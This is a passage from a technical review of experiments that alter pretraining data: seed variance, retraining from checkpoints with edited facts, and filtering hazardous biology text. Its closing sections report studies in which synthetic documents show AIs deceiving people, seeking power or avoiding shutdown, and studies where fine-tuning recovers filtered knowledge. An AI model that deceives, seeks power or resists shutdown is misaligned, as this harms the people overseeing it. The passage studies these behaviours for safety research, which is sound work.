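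Altered data can also change when a network learns something. Baherwani and colleagues trained networks of 160 million weights on artificial sequences before ordinary text, with four seeds, and stopped after 5,000 steps. In one seed, the network trained first on patterns from cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules) could solve the Mary and John task by then, while the networks trained only on ordinary text or first on brackets could not. Those other networks might have learned the task a little later, so this result doesn't show that only the altered data teaches it. Baherwani and colleagues warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions. Testing several checkpoints would at least distinguish a delay from a failure.

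*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) found that changing the seed can reverse the sign of a published effect. An earlier study had reported, from a single run, that a network with a billion weights needs 33 percent less ordinary text if it first trains on bracket sequences. Riazhskykh and colleagues repeated the experiment in smaller networks with six languages, four kinds of bracket sequence, two tokenizers and three seeds. For their smallest networks, the languages, bracket sequences and tokenizers combine into 48 setups.

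| Result across three seeds | Setups | Expected if each result were a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in all three | 20 | 6 |
| Mixed | 22 | 36 |
| Loss in all three | 6 | 6 |

The 20 consistent gains suggest that the method often helps. Seven of them are in English, the language of the original claim. The six consistent losses are no more than chance would produce. The coin-flip column is only a rough guide, because setups in the same language with the same tokenizer share their baseline runs. In nearly half of the setups, a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either a gain or a loss.

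### Whether larger models vary less

Madaan and colleagues trained ten Llama-2-7B-style models that differ only in their initial weights (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*). The table gives their results on four benchmarks at the end of training. The last column is an estimate of the share of questions on which two runs differ. This share is about $2N\sigma^2$ for $N$ questions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation as a fraction, assuming that questions vary independently.

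| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Questions that one run gets right and another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points | about 3% |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 points | about 6% |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 points | about 8% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 points | about 18% |

These shares are well below the three in eight for the small Pythia networks. The comparison is loose because kappa also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and the Pythia runs differ in data order as well. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also found less variation in larger models. With three training seeds per model, the standard deviation of its benchmark average was 0.4 to 0.6 points at 1.34 billion weights and below 0.1 at 3.33 billion. So average scores probably vary less in larger models.

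Larger models don't necessarily have the same abilities across seeds. In Zhao and colleagues' question task, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent, while six-layer networks split, with most at 100 percent and a few at 0. The larger networks could learn a rule consistently, but some learned the wrong one. Seeds matter most for abilities that a network of a given size can only just learn, and those abilities change as networks get larger.

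Madaan and colleagues' ten runs may have stopped before such a point. On MMLU in its standard format, all ten were still near the guessing rate after 210 billion tokens, so the small standard deviation of 0.5 points shows only that none of them had learned to do the task. When the researchers trained a similar model with 13 billion weights for longer, its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. Nobody knows whether the ten smaller models' scores would have jumped at the same point in training.

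Madaan and colleagues recommend scoring models by the probability they give to an answer rather than by accuracy, because probability has a much higher ratio of average to standard deviation. On COPA, the ratio is 662 for probability and 39 for accuracy. Much of that gain comes from including the guessing rate in the average. If we count only the part of the average above the guessing rate, the ratios on COPA are about 46 and 14, and on HellaSwag accuracy has the higher ratio (about 390 against 230). Probabilities are therefore more useful on short tests, including many that test a single grammatical construction.

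### Initial weights, data order and hardware

A seed usually changes several things at once, and only some collections of runs can separate them.

| Runs | What differs between them |
|---|---|
| The 25 BERT copies | Initial weights and data order together |
| The fifty main runs of *PolyPythias* | Initial weights and data order together |
| Six extra *PolyPythias* runs at 160 million weights | Only the data order in three, only the initial weights in three |
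| Ten 7B runs of Madaan and colleagues | Only the initial weights |

The six extra runs are the best public resource for this, since Madaan and colleagues haven't released their checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses them to study a stretch of training in which networks do worse than chance on a test with a repeated name. Data order alone can produce large differences on a single ability. At the lowest point, the three runs that differ only in data order scored 19, 31 and 36 percent. That range is about as wide as in three runs where everything differs, which scored from 15 to 31 percent. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), changing only the initial weights had little effect on which subjects of training text contributed most and least at each stage.

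When an experiment picks text at random, as matched random removal does, its results also vary with the sample drawn. One baseline in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* trains on randomly chosen text. At 3.33 billion weights, the standard deviation of the baseline's score was 0.45 points across random samples and 0.09 points across training seeds.

Hardware can add noise even when the seed is the same. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so two runs can differ in the last digits. Early in training, such a difference may be enough to produce a different network, as in the experiment that multiplied one weight by 1.001. But this noise is sometimes avoidable. Thomas's blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* describes training a model with 163 million weights twice with the same seed, on two rented machines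 of the same type more than a month apart, and getting final weights that were identical to the last bit.

Thomas then varied parts of the seed separately, with three runs for each comparison. Based on the losses in the post, the standard deviation was 0.019 when everything varied, 0.009 when only the initial weights did, and 0.006 when only the randomness during training did, which was chiefly dropout. (The post gives 0.012 and 0.009 for the last two because its calculation doesn't divide by the number of runs.) Thomas concludes that the initial weights matter more, but three runs are too few to establish that. The comparison with the model changes under test is more informative, since switching to another seed lowered the loss by 0.018, while limiting the size of weight updates, a common technique, had lowered it by 0.014.

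Without hardware noise, any difference between a filtered run and its baseline with the same seed must come from the changed data. But replacing a few harmless sentences would also change the network, so the researcher still needs runs with harmless changes to know how large a difference such changes make.

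## Changing facts in the data and retraining from a checkpoint

The fifty *PolyPythias* runs all started from random weights. Starting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute. A researcher loads the weights, changes the batches of text that came next in the original run, and resumes training. She also needs the text in its original order and the optimizer state, which includes running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each update. For a baseline, she resumes from the same checkpoint on the unchanged batches.

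The incremental BERT models trained for extra steps on altered text. Here the altered batches replace text the network would have trained on anyway, so both runs train for the same number of steps.

### Feminine pronouns at the end of Pythia's training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pythia*. They retrained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in this last 7 percent of training. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also repeated the last 21 percent with the same change. The rest of the text and its order stayed the same.

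In one of their tests, adapted from the WinoBias benchmark, the model reads a sentence with two occupations and chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace, for example, "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, and 50 percent means no bias. Retraining lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model's score fell below 50 percent, meaning that most of its answers went against the stereotype. Bias also fell, mostly in the larger models, on CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of text understanding, hardly changed.

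But training on text with few masculine pronouns could simply teach a model to answer "her". If half the occupations are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" scores 50 percent and looks unbiased, even if it still associates plumbers with men. Separate scores for male- and female-stereotyped occupations would show whether this happened.

### Rewriting history in four steps

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turned the method into a general recipe, which they tried on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights:

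1. Choose test items that the model learned at a particular checkpoint.
2. Search the batches just before that checkpoint for documents that match those items.
3. Replace or edit the matching documents.
4. Resume training from the previous checkpoint and test the new model on the same items.

In the fact experiments, an item counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got it right, if the model kept getting it right until step 10,000 (1B) or 30,000 (7B). Most learning happened early, so the altered stretches of training all fell within the first 3,150 steps. These were 500 steps long for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B. Each replacement document came from the next stretch of training, and more than 96 percent had exactly as many tokens as the document they replaced.

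Repeating a run from the same checkpoint on the same batches gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to training on several GPUs. They therefore ran every condition, including the unchanged one, three or five times.

In their version of the pronoun experiment, the model has to choose which of two professions a pronoun refers to, so a general preference for "her" can't determine the answer. They picked sentence pairs where the model did better on the stereotyped version, then swapped pronouns in documents that mention those professions, from male to female in one experiment and from female to male in another. These edits changed less than 1 percent of the tokens, and bias fell in both experiments and at both sizes. The tests were small, with 18 to 91 sentence pairs.

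### One fact through the matching step

The facts came from ParaRel, a set of statements about pairs of entities, such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The model has to pick the right object from a list of candidates. Nadkarni and colleagues matched documents to these facts by searching for the entities' exact names. A narrow search looked for documents containing both names, and a broad search looked for documents containing either. The table applies both searches to five invented snippets, each standing for a whole document.

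| Document | Both names | Either name | Supports the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Athens, the capital of Greece, expects a heatwave." | replaced | replaced | yes |
| "She left Greece and later taught in Athens, Ohio." | replaced | replaced | no |
| "Traffic is choking the Greek capital, says the mayor of Athens." | kept | replaced | yes |
| "Greece's parliament stands on Syntagma Square." | kept | replaced | only with a document that places the square in Athens |
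| "In 1834 the Greek king moved his capital to Athina." | kept | kept | yes |

The narrow search misses the third document because "Greek" is not "Greece", and both searches miss the last document because of the spelling. The narrow search also tends to match long documents, which are more likely to contain any two given names. In one 1B experiment, the matches were 2.9 percent of the documents but 6.1 percent of the tokens.

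The broad search catches much more, but Nadkarni and colleagues had to replace 17 to 44 percent of the documents to cover between 62 and 362 facts, because names like "Greece" appear in all sorts of text.

Accuracy fell after the narrow replacement, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation. After the broad replacement, it fell to the baseline in every experiment. Moving documents with both names to an earlier stretch of training made the model learn many, but not all, of the facts sooner.

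### How much the matched documents left unexplained

Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so for three multiple-choice benchmarks Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents with BM25, the keyword score, and with Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which uses trained networks to turn questions and documents into vectors and compares them. They replaced the top 1,000 documents for each question. The last two columns of the table give the share of the unchanged run's lead over the most-common-answer baseline that remained after the replacement.

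| Benchmark, model | Questions | Unchanged | BM25 removed | DPR removed | Left after BM25 | Left after DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 160 | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 78% | 94% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 47 | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 70% | 82% |
| SciQ, 1B | 424 | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 36% | 53% |
| MMLU, 7B | 77 | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 34% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 50 | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 75% | 84% |
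| SciQ, 7B | 353 | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 46% | 54% |

So the keyword search, BM25, failed to account for between a third and three quarters of what the models had learned, and DPR failed to account for more than half. BM25 did better partly because it picked longer documents and so replaced more text. For SciQ at 7B, it replaced 26 percent of the tokens, while DPR replaced 14 percent.

Many of the documents were poor matches. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge the 20 best-ranked documents for each item, and the share with enough information to answer the question ranged from 9.8 to 61.3 percent, depending on the dataset and search method. These judgements are rough, since GPT-5 agreed only moderately with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.54). For a question about what herpetologists study, it accepted a page about zoology degrees that mentions reptiles and snakes, although the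 right answer is reptiles and amphibians.

When a model still learns the original fact, the batches it read before the checkpoint explain more than the documents the search missed. The 7B model resumed from step 2,000 and trained on 150 altered steps, which made up 7 percent of everything it had read by the end. If documents about Greece and Athens are spread evenly through the data, the other 93 percent of them came before the checkpoint, where the experiment could not change them. For the four stretches of training in the ParaRel experiments, the altered share was 25, 17, 7 and 5 percent. Even if the search is perfect, the model may have learned the fact from documents it read long before the altered steps.

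The choice of items is another problem, because they are the ones that flipped from wrong to right during that stretch of training. The model was probably already close to the right answer on them, and almost any further training might have flipped some. They are also unstable, since repeat runs with identical batches got 10 to 22 percent of the exam questions in the table wrong.

The experiments lack a control run that replaces the same number of random documents, which would settle this. Nadkarni and colleagues instead check that accuracy on all the other items hardly changes. That rules out general damage to the model, but most of the other items are not close to flipping, so they are less sensitive to any change in the text. The missing control matters most for the broad search, which replaced 28 to 53 percent of the tokens. Some of the drop to the baseline could be the effect of a very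 different batch on unusually fragile items.

### How facts get past a filter

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, did include random removal. They started from a model with 572 million weights trained on English text and code, removed 500 facts from Persian text in several ways, and continued training the model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested each fact with a Persian question that had five possible answers, so guessing scores 20 percent. The four wrong answers are either close to the right one (other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace) or drawn at random from the same relation.

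| Persian text | Tokens removed | Accuracy, close alternatives | Accuracy, random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences with subject and object removed | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
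| No Persian training at all | n/a | 26.0% | 31.4% |

Removing sentences that name both subject and object lowered the score on the harder test by 6.6 points, and removing the remaining sentences about the subject lowered it by another 7.6. More than half of the drop therefore came from sentences that mention only one of the two entities, which a search for pairs would miss. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model connects names across neighbouring sentences, as in "Einstein moved to America in 1933. He died in Princeton." Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern using influence scores, with most of the top-scoring sentences for a fact naming just one entity.

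Persian spells many names in several ways, and any form that the researchers didn't list in the filter stays in the text. For Einstein's field of work, the filter had to look for two forms of "Einstein" and five of "physics", or ten pairs. Pronouns and descriptions are even harder to find. *LMEnt* (2025) marks every mention of an entity in the pretraining data of 12 models, including mentions that don't use its name. It reports that searching these marks worked better than searching for strings on 66 to 80 percent of entities.

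A model can also get a fact right by guessing, without having read it. Accuracy was about 10 points higher with random alternatives even after all sentences about the subject had been removed, because a Persian name makes an Iranian city a good guess. Some ParaRel facts are even easier because the question contains the answer, as in "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari", and no filter can remove that. Guesses like these should still work after the broad search of Nadkarni and colleagues, but accuracy there fell to the baseline, so guessing probably explains little of that result.

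Random removal made no difference, which is good evidence that the shorter corpus didn't cause the drop. However, the control keeps every sentence that mentions a fact's subject or object, so it slightly raises the share of factual sentences and slightly favors the baseline. Each row also comes from a single model. The 4.4-point drop that neutral sentences seem to cause is only 22 facts out of 500, and may not appear in a second run.

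### Testing the shortcut

A network retrained from a checkpoint keeps whatever it learned before that checkpoint. The experiment by Oji and colleagues is a useful test of this because the earlier data were in another language and script. After they removed every Persian sentence about the subjects, the model still answered correctly in Persian on 103 of the 258 facts it knew in English (40 percent) and on 59 of the other 242 (24 percent). English accuracy stayed above 51 percent in all the Persian-trained versions, helped by some English text mixed into the training.

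Which facts survived depended on how often their subjects had appeared in earlier training. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model did little better than the one with no Persian training, while on those with 100,000 to 10 million it reached 46 to 51 percent. Filtering only the late data will therefore underestimate how much a model depends on text about famous people and places. Nadkarni and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing facts that the checkpoint still gets wrong, but a model can answer wrongly and still have considerable partial knowledge of a fact.

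The effect of a batch may depend on when in training the network sees it. In Pythia, the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, and it stays at 10 to 11 percent of the peak for the last 7 percent of training. Late text therefore changes the weights less, but less training follows to overwrite what the network learned from it. *LMEnt* cites earlier findings that pretrained models struggle to learn new facts. Biderman and colleagues found that timing hardly matters for word-for-word memorisation, because the passages that their 12-billion-weight model could recite were spread evenly over its training. This may not hold for answering questions about a passage, which is a broader skill than reciting it.

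Results from short runs can also fail to carry over to longer ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, tested rewritten versions of factual pages in short continued-pretraining runs, but the longer pretraining runs did not bring the expected gains on tests of factual knowledge. The long runs also used a much larger corpus with many other documents, so their length may not be the cause.

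Nadkarni and colleagues test the model as soon as the altered stretch of training ends. A network that hasn't learned a fact about Athens by step 2,000 could well learn it at step 2,500, when Athens next appears in the data. Their results show that the documents affect when a model learns a fact, but they don't show whether the finished model would lack it.

**One early history.** All the runs in such an experiment share everything up to the checkpoint. That removes most of the seed variance, and it also ties the result to one history. Suppose the true effect of removing some documents varies between histories with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and between repeats from one checkpoint with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $H$ histories and $k$ repeats of each, the average effect has variance

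$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{H} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Hk}$$

If $\sigma_h$ is 3 points and $\sigma_r$ is 2, five repeats from one checkpoint give a standard error of 3.1 points, but someone who looked only at the spread among those repeats would report 0.9. One run from each of five histories requires the same number of altered runs and gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The error bars in *Rewriting History* reflect only the spread among repeats from one checkpoint, because the repeats of Nadkarni and colleagues differ only in hardware noise. They show how reliably the documents matter to that OLMo model at that step, which is the right measure for someone studying that model.

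To support a claim about training in general, the researcher would have to branch from checkpoints of runs trained with different seeds. The ten *PolyPythias* runs of the 410-million-weight model could be used if their optimizer states are available.

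## Filtering hazardous knowledge and writing about AI from pretraining data

A network resumed from a checkpoint keeps what it learned earlier. Two teams avoided this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents related to the knowledge behind biological weapons, because a model that never learned it should be safer to release. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) removed or added writing about AI systems to see whether models come to behave like the AI in their training text.

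Both teams' main filters removed 8 to 9 percent of the pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless. The filtered models changed in the direction the teams expected, but it is less clear how much of the change came from removing the target data and how much from removing the harmless documents.

### A blocklist and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of richer text in a phase they call annealing. Half of the annealing text was new web pages, and the rest was mostly instructions with answers, academic papers and Wikipedia.

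The filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of technical terms that a language model picked out from 15,231 papers, which experts had labelled as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document containing at least two of them. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents can clear some of the flagged documents.

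| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: blocklist alone in pretraining, both stages in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak: both stages throughout, with a higher bar for removal | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The weak filter removes a flagged document if the classifier gives it at least a 1 percent chance of being a target. The extra weak filter removes it only if that chance is at least 50 percent. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the two stages combined in other ways.

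All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some documents twice. In the annealing data for the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents by repeating ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This keeps the share of scientific writing about the same, which repeating random web pages would not do.

### Recall and precision

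Recall is the share of target documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are targets. A broad filter has high recall but low precision. If a model trained on the filtered text does worse on a biology test, it may be missing the target facts, general biology, or practice with technical prose.

Precision also depends on how common the targets are. If a share $\pi$ of documents are targets, and the filter catches a share $r$ of them but also flags a share $f$ of the harmless documents, then

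$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent. About 43 percent of the test documents were targets, a far higher share than in web text. These figures imply that the blocklist flagged about 54 percent of the harmless documents, most of which were general biology papers.

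The extra weak filter allows a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on the real corpus. If the 0.94 percent of pretraining documents that it removed are roughly the right ones, only 11 percent of what the blocklist removed was target data. This is plausible given the documents that O'Brien and colleagues sampled from the annealing text. Even with the classifier's help, the weak filter had removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code.

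The 98 percent recall is uncertain because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers behind the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams to add variety, but they didn't measure recall on the pretraining text because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

### What the filtered models lost

The target test was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. Many of its questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the model scores each answer separately without seeing the others. Random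 guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

| Pretraining filter / annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% |
| Blocklist / both stages (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% |
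| Both stages / blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% |

All four filtered models dropped to about the guessing rate on the cloze questions. On multiple choice, they lost roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The last three columns are general tests of exam knowledge, everyday physics and reading. Filtering changed those scores little, except for a 7-point gain on LAMBADA with the weak filter. That gain is doubtful because, in another comparison, O'Brien and colleagues report 51.9 percent for what appears to be the same unfiltered model, which would shrink the gain to about 2 points.

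The table also tests the effect of precision. Using both stages throughout put many harmless documents back into the corpus but hardly changed the target scores, so removing the harmless documents that the classifier cleared contributes little to the drop. The scores can't be used to rank the filters, because the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.6 points on multiple choice and 1.3 on cloze.

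This comparison would be stronger if it included the model trained with the extra weak filter, which removed only a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues left that model out of their table of results, but they released it, so anyone could run the same tests on it without training a model.

### Lost facts or lost biology

General benchmarks are a weak check on collateral damage, since a filter that removes biology papers is unlikely to affect a model's answers about everyday physics. O'Brien and colleagues also set aside MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to test harmless knowledge closely related to what the filter targets. Their conclusion that filtering did no net damage covers only subjects outside biology.

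*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives figures for filtering medical text, a related subject. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages. Their filter ranked documents by medical content and removed the top 20 percent of the corpus, although they counted only the top 5 percent as medical. The table shows how much filtering raised the models' loss on the correct answers to test questions, so a higher number means more damage.

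| Model size (weights) | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 224M | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 521M | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 1.03B | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |

Dropping whole documents damaged the model's knowledge of biology a quarter to a third as much as its knowledge of medicine, and general subjects hardly at all. Glarou and Jaggi also tried hiding individual medical tokens instead. This did nearly twice as much damage to medicine, or more, but the damage to biology grew in proportion, so the more precise method was no more selective. Some of the damage to biology is unavoidable, since medicine depends on biology and a model that knows less of one should know less of the other.

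O'Brien and colleagues ran three experiments that help to separate the target facts from general skill with biology.

One test used 1,000 new questions, written with a language model's help from the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. So the filtered models could still read technical biology but were missing the facts. However, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the test would only detect severe damage.

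Another experiment checked whether the filter had removed exam-like text and left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 extra exam questions, after screening the questions with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the target test, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

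In the third experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the target papers with false information and mixed the results into the annealing text, to see whether this would suppress the knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' target scores. False papers can't teach true facts, so the models must have become better at guessing, as O'Brien and colleagues also suspect.

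The 405 easily guessed questions fit this explanation. The unfiltered model scored 73 percent on them, the weakly filtered model 57 and the strongly filtered model 49. The weak filter had kept more scientific writing in the annealing text, which seems to have helped with guessing. On the other 868 questions, the two filtered models scored within a point of each other. The 8-point gap between them on the easy questions is only about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive at best. Still, reporting only the full benchmark score would have combined the effects of losing facts and losing fluency.

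A stronger control would remove the same number of documents from a different specialty, such as plant genetics, with a similar share of scientific papers. If a model trained without them kept its target score, the filtered model's drop would have to come from removing the flagged documents in particular. Removing random web pages would be a poor control because few of them resemble scientific papers.

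### How much a small leak can teach

Glarou and Jaggi mainly study a further defence, in which training repeatedly raises the model's loss on some of the removed documents. To test it, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until its loss on other PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model. The filtered models needed very little text to reach that loss.

| Model size (weights) | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens |
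|---|---|---|
| 113M | 130,000 | 0.006% |
| 224M | 120,000 | 0.003% |
| 521M | 120,000 | 0.001% |
| 1.03B | 100,000 | 0.0005% |

The shares assume 20 pretraining tokens per weight, which is roughly what Glarou and Jaggi used. For the largest model, 100,000 tokens is about 0.01 percent of the text they counted as medical. If leaked documents had the same effect as fine-tuning text, a filter with 99.99 percent recall would miss enough text to undo the filtering.

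Leaked documents probably teach much less than that. The fine-tuning text came all at once at the end of training, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that restored the loss fastest. A leaked document is one among millions, and the model then trains on billions of other tokens. Timing made a large difference in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Their model chose misaligned answers 0.9 percent of the time when they added 500 million tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AI in a short final phase, and 9.2 percent of the time when they spread 5.5 billion tokens of such text over the whole of training.

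Loss on PubMed text also falls when a model learns things other than medical knowledge. Medical papers have their own vocabulary, abbreviations and section headings, and a model can learn much of this from a few dozen papers.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning for much longer, as measured by a test of facts. The researchers fine-tuned them on two passes through 24,453 target papers, 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then had safety training to suppress it. The contrast with the 100,000 tokens in *DETER* is probably mostly due to the different measures, since answering questions about specific findings is harder than imitating the style of a medical paper. Model size and the choice of target could matter too.

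By a rough estimate, the leak in *Deep Ignorance* was well below the size of that attack. The corpus had 410 million documents averaging about 1,200 tokens each. If the 0.94 percent that the extra weak filter removed are the targets the blocklist caught, and the blocklist caught 98 percent of all targets, then it missed about 79,000 documents, or nearly 100 million tokens. The model should learn less from these, spread through 500 billion tokens, than from 305 million tokens of concentrated papers. But if the real recall on web text was 80 percent, the leak would be about 960,000 documents, and this argument would no longer work.

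Neither paper's fine-tuning experiment directly measures the effect of a leak. To do so, as with the AANNs, a researcher would have to return known shares of the flagged documents to the corpus, say 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, and pretrain a model on each version.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues used the same architecture and web corpus as O'Brien and colleagues, and their unfiltered model started from the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining checkpoint. A second phase of 50 billion tokens, which they call midtraining, included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions.

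Tice and colleagues filtered documents with a blocklist and no classifier. The filter removed any document that mentioned a fictional rogue AI, an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a general term such as "LLM". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.30 percent of pretraining documents and 7.88 percent of midtraining documents. Tice and colleagues replaced these with random documents from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered model trained on 453.5 billion distinct tokens out of 500 billion.

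The filter's list of terms was designed to catch all 230 examples of text about hostile AI or similar beings in a hand-labelled set, while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. Its recall on new text is probably lower, because it was tuned on those examples. Precision was a lower priority than recall. "Machine learning" and "transformers" were among the most common triggers, and the filter removed many documents about science, software and military matters, probably including some about electrical transformers.

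For the conditions with added text, Tice and colleagues had language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one set, and in the other it deceives people, seeks power or avoids being shut down. Each set made up about 1 percent of the training tokens.

The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned option (in keeping with what the AI's developers and users want) and a misaligned one. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of them from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents cover the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives each model's results after the same fine-tuning, with an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

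| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| AI text removed, aligned AI added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. However, those questions are similar to the others, because the same language model wrote all of them from AI safety texts. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction about kind and helpful AI characters, the effect was much smaller. They think the main reason may be that their synthetic documents closely matched the test.

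The aligned and misaligned documents are good controls for each other. The same kinds of model wrote both sets, in similar numbers and about the same scenarios, so the main difference is what the AI in them chooses. This design avoids the confounds of deleting data, as the gender-swapped text for BERT did. Article scores differ by 42 points between models trained on the two sets, which is better evidence that the content matters than comparing either model with the unfiltered one.

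### What removing AI text removed

The effect of the filter alone is harder to interpret. The unfiltered model's rate of 45 percent is close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so it had no strong preference for misbehaviour in general. After filtering, the rate fell to 31 percent. Tice and colleagues conclude that ordinary writing about AI makes models less aligned.

The filtered model may also have known too little about AI to connect the scenarios with anything it had read. On a personality test, its answers moved closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor grasp of how an "AI system" behaves. On the misalignment test, its answers moved away from 50 percent, so random guessing doesn't explain the result. But the model might have treated "You are an artificial intelligence" as a meaningless phrase and chosen what a decent person would do. Asking both models the same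 questions with a human employee in the AI's place would test this, because the filtered model's advantage should disappear if it is specific to AI.

A preference for the first option can also distort a two-option test. Tice and colleagues ask every question in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50 percent. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for the first option. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40 and 60 percent of the time, so the preference would account for only about one point of the 14-point gap.

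Capability scores are a weak check on the effects of losing technical prose. After fine-tuning, the unfiltered model averaged 49 percent across seven benchmarks and the filtered model averaged 48 percent. None of the benchmarks separately tests software or computer science, the subjects the blocklist was most likely to damage.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no particular facts. In their tests, a smaller model whose developers had filtered harmful text from its training data was more vulnerable to some attacks than an unfiltered version. The results for AI text partly fit this explanation. Removing AI text made a 14-point difference before fine-tuning and a 6-point difference afterwards, while adding text had a larger and more durable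 effect.

### What the remaining text does to the scores

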